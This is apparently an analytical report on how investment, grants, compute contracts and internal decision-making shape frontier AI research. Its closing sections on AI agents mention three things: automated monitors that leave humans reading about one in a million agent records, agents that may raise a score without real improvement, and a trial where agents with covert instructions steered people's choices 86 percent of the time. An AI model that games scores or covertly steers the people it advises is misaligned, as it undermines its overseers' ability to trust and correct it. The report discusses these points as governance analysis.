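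The gap is also growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and calculates that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. A two-year-old figure for private investment is therefore badly out of date. According to Your AI Reference (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Together, those two rounds came to far more than investors put into all American AI companies in 2024.

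Money raised is a poor measure of research because companies may hold it for years. Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. PitchBook (2026), counting earlier in the year, put the amount raised at $126.8 billion. Whichever total is right, most of the money had not yet paid for any research.

Reported losses are also misleading. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of this came from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments, mainly because the company had become more valuable (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, after a $2 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

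### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute

Published figures for Anthropic's future compute bill range from about $276 billion to about $900 billion. The company's first public filing, on 26 October 2026, left the grand total blank, as Rijo points out, so readers added up the parts themselves.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Forlini gave the same figure for deals that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, then added $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion deal on 31 December 2025, but this is doubtful because the sum covers various providers and the date is the end of an accounting year. *Anthropic's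 IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted only $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started by the end of June.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used a draft of Anthropic's filing to break down its compute commitments by supplier. The total could reach $750 billion, but up to $150 billion of that was still under negotiation. Mowshowitz read the public filing as showing commitments of roughly $800 billion. On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the missing total of $895.4 billion, which included agreements made after September. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

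A much smaller figure may matter more for research. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Total | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to three cloud companies, due as they deliver capacity |
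| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not started |
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future leases; by Forlini's account, for one to 20 years from 2026 or 2027 |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | Deals by supplier, including some still under negotiation |
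| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases up to 2045, including deals made after September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, as of 10 November |

None of these is a yearly figure. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to fall before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, averaging about $30 billion a year. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, less than twice what the company was already spending at its third-quarter rate.

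The total also depends on how firm a commitment must be to count. The $895.4 billion figure includes about $213.8 billion for agreements that Anthropic could end or that would start only if certain conditions were met. Without them, the total is about $682 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expected to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding these to the $895.4 billion gives up to $1.07 trillion, so the same document can support either total.

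Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show that a deal's headline value may far exceed what the companies have firmly committed to. Forlini reports deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), put the first deal at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any moment was closer to $4 billion. The short notice period also gives SpaceX some leverage, because it owns xAI, a rival lab, and could take the compute back within three months.

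A ranking of AI companies by capital spending would put Anthropic, one of the largest frontier labs, near the bottom, because it rents most of its machines. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

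These contracts can affect research even though none of them specifies a research topic. If a lab must pay for computing capacity even when it sits unused, running fewer experiments saves little money. The lab can still move that capacity to safety research or to customers, but only customers help pay for it. Slowing down is therefore more expensive under these contracts than it would be if the lab paid for compute by the hour.

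Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to limit that pressure. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can meet its obligations if demand falls short. This caution has also been expensive, because in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic needed $5 billion of compute at short notice, which cost considerably more than capacity reserved years ahead.

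### How a grant steers research

Investors mostly fund a company as a whole, whereas grant-makers usually pay for particular work. Grant-makers can influence the subject of that work when they invite proposals, choose reviewers and decide on renewal.

A call for proposals defines which questions are suitable for funding. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a list of research problems alongside its Alignment Project. The project funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, and began with £15 million for grants of up to £1 million each. The list included problems suited to mathematicians and economists. A call like this can attract people who had never considered working on the subject, but anyone whose idea does not fit must adapt it or look for funding elsewhere.

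Reviewers then judge the applications, and their backgrounds affect the results. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 15 medical research proposals. These reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their expertise and to highly novel ones. A funder may therefore not get unusual work even if it asks for it.

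Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at judging the quality of that related work. Excluding these reviewers would have reduced bias, but the loss of expertise would have outweighed the benefit. Funders face the same choice in a young field such as AI safety, but with fewer alternatives, because the few experts know one another well.

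Grant renewal steers research mainly through expectation, since a researcher who needs another grant in three years has a reason to choose work that will produce papers by then. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people for longer and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced many more high-impact papers, but also more that attracted little notice, and they explored newer subjects. The institute chooses scientists for their promise, so some of the difference may come from the scientists themselves rather than the funding terms.

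### The cost of moving scientists to a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how far money can shift research. Most NIH grants support topics that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also runs competitions that set aside money for a specific subject. Myers compared scientists' earlier work with the subject of each competition, then looked at who applied.

Scientists applied more often when the subject was close to their own work and when more money was available. Comparing the strength of these two tendencies gives a price for changing topic. Suppose a scientist is as likely to enter a $1 million competition in her own subject as a $3 million one in a neighbouring subject, and has a 20 percent chance of winning either. The move costs an extra $2 million in prize money, or $400,000 in expected funding. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.)

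Myers found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Targeted competitions were still not necessarily wasteful, because they attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

The estimate could be wrong if the NIH offered the most money in subjects that scientists already wanted to enter. It would then overstate the effect of money, and getting a scientist to change subjects would cost even more than estimated. An application is also only an early sign of change, since applicants can describe old work in new terms.

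Getting researchers to change subject may cost less in AI than in biology. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and skills, while two machine learning projects often share the same code and chips. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied what happened when Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap games accessory, unexpectedly gave computer scientists a motion sensor they could adapt. Researchers moved towards topics further from their earlier work without needing a targeted grant, and those who had never worked on motion sensing moved the most. A free AI model or a donation of compute could have a similar effect, which a study that counted only grants could easily miss.

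Other features of AI make it more expensive to steer researchers. Some questions need access to the largest models, which no ordinary grant can buy. A grant also has to compete with what frontier labs pay, and someone who leaves a lab for a university may lose shares worth far more than the grant. Myers's result probably overstates the cost of moving an academic between two neighbouring topics in machine learning, and understates the cost of drawing a researcher out of a lab. It has little bearing on people already inside a lab, since their managers can reassign them.

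### Public programmes

The most ambitious American programme, the Genesis Mission, mainly applies AI to other sciences. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies, and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. The order named fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and required the department to list at least 20 challenges. In December the department announced more than $320 million in initial investments.

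Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that the Genesis programme is more a geopolitical decision than a scientific one, and that its priorities and deadlines come from national security and competition with China. The programme's stated aims support this reading, but military needs also justified ARPA's early AI funding, and researchers still chose most of the projects. The essay does not follow individual grants, so it cannot show how much freedom scientists have under Genesis.

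Jeannot also points out that computing equipment becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners are under pressure to use it intensively at once. A scientist takes longer to train but can still be producing knowledge 30 years later. A programme that has bought the machines may therefore prefer research questions that keep them in use. A lab that has to pay for reserved compute is in a similar position.

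The National AI Research Resource was meant to let American academics study AI without depending on a company. A government task force estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Only a much smaller version exists, a pilot that the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. The first call for projects concentrated on safe and trustworthy AI, and later calls were broader. Because companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contributed some of the computing and software, academics still rely partly on the industry.

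Governments can also steer research by withdrawing money. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including work on misinformation, and within weeks it had ended more than a thousand. The administration then proposed cutting the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026, while largely protecting AI and quantum research. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. The proposal could still have steered some computer scientists and physicists towards AI, which would have looked like the safest subject to those planning their next application before Congress decided.

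European programmes are smaller than their headline figures. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, most of which was to come from private investors. The Commission aims to spend about €1 billion a year on AI through its own research programmes. RAISE, a pilot to pool computing, data and talent for scientists who use AI, started in November 2025 with €107 million.

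Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gives individual programme directors unusual power. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with one director's thesis that mathematical proofs could guarantee an AI system's safety, and applicants proposed ways to pursue it. The Alignment Project is less centralised. Its fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, but the AI Security Institute runs the programme.

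Governments have also begun to coordinate their priorities. In October 2026, 17 countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, an agenda for AI in government research that covers access to data, computing and research integrity (Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). Its effect will depend on whether national agencies include those subjects in their own funding calls.

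Most of these programmes fund scientific uses of AI, shared computing or safety. They give governments little say over how frontier labs make their models more capable, because the labs don't need the money.

### Philanthropic programmes

Philanthropies concentrate on a few subjects and can have more effect there than their budgets suggest. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (as it was then called) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, including tests of whether a model only pretends to accept its training and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and asked applicants to start with a statement of no more than 300 words. Young researchers can learn from such a list which problems might support a career.

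Schmidt Sciences takes a broader approach in its AI2050 programme, which asks researchers to imagine that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050, and to work on the problems people had to solve to get there. Its list of hard problems includes safety, economic disruption and scientific discovery. In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects under a separate programme on the science of AI safety.

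The OpenAI Foundation could become much larger than either. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to two areas, curing diseases and what it called AI resilience. It gave no deadline, so the commitment, like Anthropic's compute contracts, can't be compared with a yearly budget. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on causes that also included jobs and community programmes. It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety research.

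Philanthropic money has also changed a public agency's agenda. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that use machine learning, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Academics could then win a public grant, with its usual peer review, for work on a subject that a private donor had helped add to the agency's agenda. In resource dependence terms, the NSF hardly needed the money, so its decision to take part suggests that its own staff already saw some merit in the subject.

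Even a large philanthropy can no longer buy a place inside a frontier lab. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money itself. The same $30 million would pay for less than seven hours of compute at the rate Anthropic paid in the third quarter of 2026.

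### Is the money for AI safety too concentrated?

Critics worry that a few rich donors with similar beliefs have decided what AI safety means. McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, estimated that Open Philanthropy alone had given roughly $336 million to the subject. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the consequences in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain one community, rooted in effective altruism and concern about human extinction. The same community recruits newcomers, funds them and judges their work.

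If the study is right, a donor can shape a field without rejecting many proposals, because newcomers learn what is worth studying before they apply. This would resemble Lukes's idea of power over what people want. But the study describes a culture and cannot establish what people in that culture would have researched without the money. Some probably entered the field because they already held the donors' views.

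*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides evidence that the donors did not define the whole subject. The researchers reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found a wide range of practical concerns, such as robustness against hostile inputs, that do not depend on a belief in extreme risk. But the review covers published papers, and much of the work that philanthropies support appears as blog posts and reports.

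The donors' main defence is that nobody else would have paid. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Few public agencies then had a programme on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the topic had little commercial value. OpenAI later failed to give its own safety team the compute it had promised, which makes the argument more believable because it shows that a company may underfund such work even after publicly calling it important.

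DARPA started programmes on explaining AI decisions and on assuring the safety of autonomous systems in 2017, and on defending models against deception in 2019, so "nobody" is too strong for safety research as a whole. The defence is stronger for research on future systems that might resist control, but it has weakened since 2023, as the British government and the labs themselves began to fund that work.

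A donor who was right to fund a neglected subject may still have too much influence over it. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 exposed this danger. FTX's philanthropic arm had promised more than $100 million in grants that year, some of them for AI safety. Many recipients had to seek new funding, and Open Philanthropy was one of the few alternatives. A second large donor with the same priorities would have made their funding more secure, but would not have widened the range of research questions.

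New money may add to the problem, since much of it will come from the labs' own success. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26 percent would be worth more than $220 billion, although new shares will have reduced the percentage. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an offering price of $70 to $78 a share. In that range, the 846.8 million shares Anthropic has set aside for public benefit would be worth between $59 billion and $66 billion. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

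Donors with such holdings could pay for safety research on a scale that governments have not attempted. They would also have a financial reason to prefer research that makes AI products safer to sell over research that might justify selling fewer of them. They may not act on this motive. Comparing what they fund before and after they sell their shares would help show whether they do, provided the sale did not also change how much they had to give.

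## How research directions are chosen inside the labs

People inside a lab decide which projects get the compute and staff that money from investors and customers pays for. Researchers propose far more projects than a lab can run at full scale, so whoever chooses among them has much of the authority over the research agenda. Most public accounts of how these choices are made come from OpenAI's leaders and former employees, in interviews, blog posts and court documents, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said less.

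### From a proposal to a large training run

Many ideas start with one researcher or a small group. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped build its coding agent, Codex, described research there as very bottom-up in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). When he arrived in 2024 and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. Small groups had built three or four prototypes of Codex, usually without asking permission, before the company decided to launch one. He also noticed that researchers tended to ignore problems they considered boring or already solved. Some gaps in a lab's agenda may therefore come from researchers' tastes rather than a manager's refusal.

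OpenAI's GPT models also grew out of one person's experiments. *What OpenAI Really Wants* (Levy, 2023) describes how Alec Radford, then 23, trained a language model on two billion Reddit comments and got poor results. OpenAI's leaders continued to back him, and its president, Greg Brockman, recalled the reaction as "Alec is great, let him do his thing". Radford next tried product reviews and then the transformer, a neural network design that Google had just published. The transformer worked much better, and OpenAI started putting large amounts of compute into the approach only after that.

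Scaling up an experiment means taking chips from something else, so it needs approval. Brockman described OpenAI's process in an October 2025 interview. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of applications, Fidji Simo, divided compute between research and products. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of research, Mark Chen, then divided the research share among projects, and a small team reassigned chips as projects ended. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because so many of the requests were good.

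Chen told the *Core Memory* podcast that December that he and Pachocki reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every month or two. If they spent two eight-hour days on each review, they would have just over three minutes per project. In Aghion and Tirole's model, principals this busy accept most of what better-informed subordinates propose. Pachocki and Chen may therefore have had formal authority over all 300 projects but real authority only over the few that needed the most compute.

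A formal veto matters most for the few largest projects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "responsible scaling officers" (the executives who oversee a lab's safety policy) still make the decisions that would be costly or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as approving an expensive training run or deploying a model inside the company. A smaller project can end without any such decision, because a researcher who gets no compute cannot test the idea at scale.

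Emails filed as exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show an early example of an outsider attaching conditions to compute. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of compute for $10 million and wanted OpenAI to help promote its products in return. Musk, then a major funder of OpenAI, objected strongly. Sam Altman returned with terms that left any promotion to "OpenAI's sole discretion". The disputed condition was about marketing, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted to influence what OpenAI studied.

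All these sources describe the procedure better than its results. Leaders have talked about ranking projects but have not released the rankings, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals came last or why.

### How the labs divide their compute

Chen said that the allocation of compute shows OpenAI's staff what the company's priorities are, and it could also show outsiders. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic says it tracks its own allocation because it shows where developers are focusing their efforts and how this changes, and because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

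*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is the best-known estimate of how a lab divides its compute. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. These proportions are approximate because the estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch AI's own calculations of what particular models cost to train.

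If this is right, most of the compute that OpenAI's leaders allocated to research did not lead to a product. Someone who judged the lab's agenda by its released models would miss the approaches it abandoned and the work that was still too early to release.

The figures for 2026 are less detailed. Anthropic's published spending does not separate research from serving customers. The company estimates that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but it does not break down the rest. METR planned to verify how much compute went to safety when it reviewed Anthropic's research that autumn, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, that check was dropped midway through the review.

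Some individual researchers now control large budgets. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of compute a day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. At that rate, one researcher would use up the largest grant from Britain's Alignment Project (£1 million) in about two months. These are the heaviest users, but their spending suggests that leaders can give people they trust substantial compute without ranking each experiment.

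Compute can also be a misleading measure of importance. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with about 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The project made headlines around the world, but at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens it would have cost $1.3 million, less than 0.03 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. That excludes the cost of developing the model, which would be far larger.

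### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured "to date", the most specific public promise a lab had made about its compute. Kahn's sources said OpenAI never came close to keeping it. Even if OpenAI had kept it, the pledge would have lost much of its value, because the amount would not have grown with the company.

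Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its mid-2023 compute for the team and held that amount constant while its compute spending tripled each year, the rate in You's calculation. The team's share of spending would have fallen to 6.7 percent by mid-2024, 2.2 percent by mid-2025 and 0.7 percent by mid-2026. The true figures would depend on how much future capacity OpenAI had already reserved when it made the promise. A lab that wanted to protect safety research for several years would have to promise a share of whatever compute it had each year.

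The 6 percent that Anthropic reported in 2026 is a share of its research compute, while the 20 percent that OpenAI promised was a share of all its compute. If Anthropic divided its compute between research and customers as OpenAI did in 2024, safety work would have taken about 4 percent of Anthropic's total. Even so, 4 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2026 is probably much more than 20 percent of OpenAI's in 2023.

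After disbanding the team in May 2024, OpenAI continued to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Co-founder John Schulman took charge of it but left for Anthropic three months later. He wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the work. Jan Leike, who had also moved to Anthropic, had complained in May that the work lacked support. Both men were in a position to know, but neither gave figures, and OpenAI has not published how much of the promised compute it provided.

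### Product deadlines and closed research groups

Product deadlines can limit how long researchers have to study a model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

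Commercial pressure can also influence which research directions labs choose. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on models that reason through problems step by step, left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Financial Times reported the following month that the company was putting improvements to ChatGPT ahead of longer-term work, and that researchers on other projects struggled to get compute. Chen rejected this, saying that long-term research still took most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves.

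Epoch AI's figures for 2024 are compatible with Chen's reply but don't settle the dispute, because research compute includes work on the next version of ChatGPT. According to the Financial Times, Tworek wanted more resources for continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. Pachocki thought the existing approach was more promising. Tworek may have lost a scientific argument to the person who controlled the compute, but it is unclear whether Pachocki would have judged the idea differently if OpenAI had not had a product to defend.

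Meta's closure of its protein-folding group is a clearer example of commercial pressure on research. The group of about a dozen scientists had built a language model for proteins and used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million of them. Meta disbanded it in 2023 as part of a shift towards AI products that could make money, the Financial Times reported. Former members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, to continue the research.

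### Who decides what a lab publishes

OpenAI once made publication central to its public image, but its founders discussed limits on it within weeks of announcing the lab. In January 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building powerful AI. He argued that everyone should benefit from the results but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI chose to publish the exchange, which helped its case, in 2024 after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission.

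By 2023 OpenAI was openly withholding technical details. It left GPT-4's size, design and training method out of its report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Because both reasons support the same policy, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, placing a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and requiring researchers to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the original transformer paper under the new rules. Google DeepMind still publishes a great deal, and a six-month embargo delays results without suppressing them. But researchers who want a public reputation have a reason to choose subjects that will pass the review.

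Limits on publication also affect research into AI's impact on society. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. He wrote that some publishing restrictions are reasonable in a company but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research was coming under pressure to serve as advocacy. OpenAI responded that it had widened the scope of that research.

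Cunningham then helped to write METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The lab had the right to redact confidential information from the report. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable if sharing evidence about the pace of research could itself increase that pace. But the right to redact also gives the lab control over what the public can learn about its agenda, even when somebody else writes the report. METR reduced that control by insisting on the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

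### Changes of direction on scientific grounds

Labs also drop research because it isn't working or because something else is working better. OpenAI closed its robotics group in October 2020, a year after the group taught a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and moved the staff to other projects. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the group, later said that other fields had far more data and so were progressing faster. OpenAI had hardly any products to protect at the time, which makes this scientific explanation more convincing, although experiments with robots were also expensive and slow.

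Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, announced a similar change in December 2026. The team had aimed to explain neural networks completely, but this had proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would now focus on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text had worked better, and Anthropic was already using them in monitors for its models. The team did not, however, consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

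The team gave scientific reasons for its choice of method, but the 18-month limit also depends on how soon the team expects more dangerous models. That depends partly on how fast Anthropic and its competitors choose to develop them. The researchers may have chosen their methods freely within a timetable that others set. Internal drafts would help show whether the team proposed the change or managers asked for quicker results.

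OpenAI's work on mathematics also has no obvious customer. On 6 October 2026 the company released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, according to Seskir's *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026). Results in theoretical physics followed on 26 October. Such problems are scientifically useful because they require long chains of reasoning, and a computer can check many of the proofs, so researchers can tell whether a model has improved.

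A famous solution is also excellent publicity, and OpenAI has not released the deliberations that would show which reason counted for more. The source of one of the key ideas is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up its approach to the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the direction of one of OpenAI's best-known projects came partly from outside the company, including from a rival's employee.

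Mathematicians have objected to how such choices affect them. An advisory group on mathematics and AI warned that letting companies appoint the researchers who interpret AI results could encourage the field to align itself with company priorities. OpenAI let outside working groups reach their own conclusions independently and help decide how it would release results. According to Seskir, it also acknowledged that choosing the groups' first organisers influenced who took part and who got early access. But the groups began with existing results, so their independence did not extend to the original choice of problems.

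### How much do AI agents decide?

AI systems now do much of the labs' research, which raises the question of whether they also influence what the labs study. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three functions that a lab can hand over to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They divide decision-making into setting directions and authorising major steps.

| Function | Examples | Who performed it in late 2026 |
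|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Writing code, running experiments | Mostly agents |
| Reviewing it | Checking quality, looking for harmful behaviour | Mostly automated monitors; people check a small sample |
| Setting directions | Choosing research questions and experiments | People, though agents design some experiments |
| Authorising major steps | Approving a large training run or a release | Senior staff |

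Agents write more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Review of their work is becoming automated too. Automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read about one in a million of all records, or fewer.

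Anthropic said in its September report on the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. By the company's definition, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. At the level below, "collaborates", agents do large parts of the work, but people direct them closely and put the parts together. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least that level, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

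The 26 percent therefore measures how freely Claude carries out requests, which people still make. Commentators have sometimes read more into it. Wheatley describes the stage at which AI leads as one where it decides such things as the direction of research. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the figure as a sign that agents are increasingly making decisions on safety and deployment, but later in the report they call decision-making the least advanced of the three functions and confirm that people still set the higher-level directions. OpenAI likewise reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

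One experiment shows how much AI agents can do once people have chosen a research direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes asking a group of Claude agents how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, a question OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

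The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that is good at raising a score may find changes that improve only that score, and someone still has to notice this and decide whether the line of research is worth continuing.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make smaller choices of direction. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the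 results don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. The rise between the two dates is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

Agents have done much worse when asked to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran on recent frontier models. The models had to match the improvement from a paper they had never seen, whose method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, even though the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test used a single paper, so the percentage could be very different for another method.

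METR reached a similar judgement inside Anthropic. According to a summary by the environmental organisation Globaia, METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of a recent speed-up, but found that AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's research agenda includes building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal set by people.

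Anthropic addresses the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research and that AI has not mastered it. It replies that great new ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. This is a reasonable answer about how fast AI will advance, but it doesn't settle who sets the agenda, because the few choices that people keep may determine what all the agents work on. If one researcher can direct work that once needed a large team, authority could become more concentrated among the people who assign goals and compute. Staff who used to influence projects by carrying them out would lose some of that influence.

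Agents could also gain real authority without anyone giving them the right to decide. An agent that prepares options for a busy researcher to approve would be in the position of Aghion and Tirole's well-informed subordinate. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose it 86 percent of the time. A lab's senior scientists may take more care over an expensive training run than participants take in a trial, but they would have less time for each decision as the number of proposals grew.

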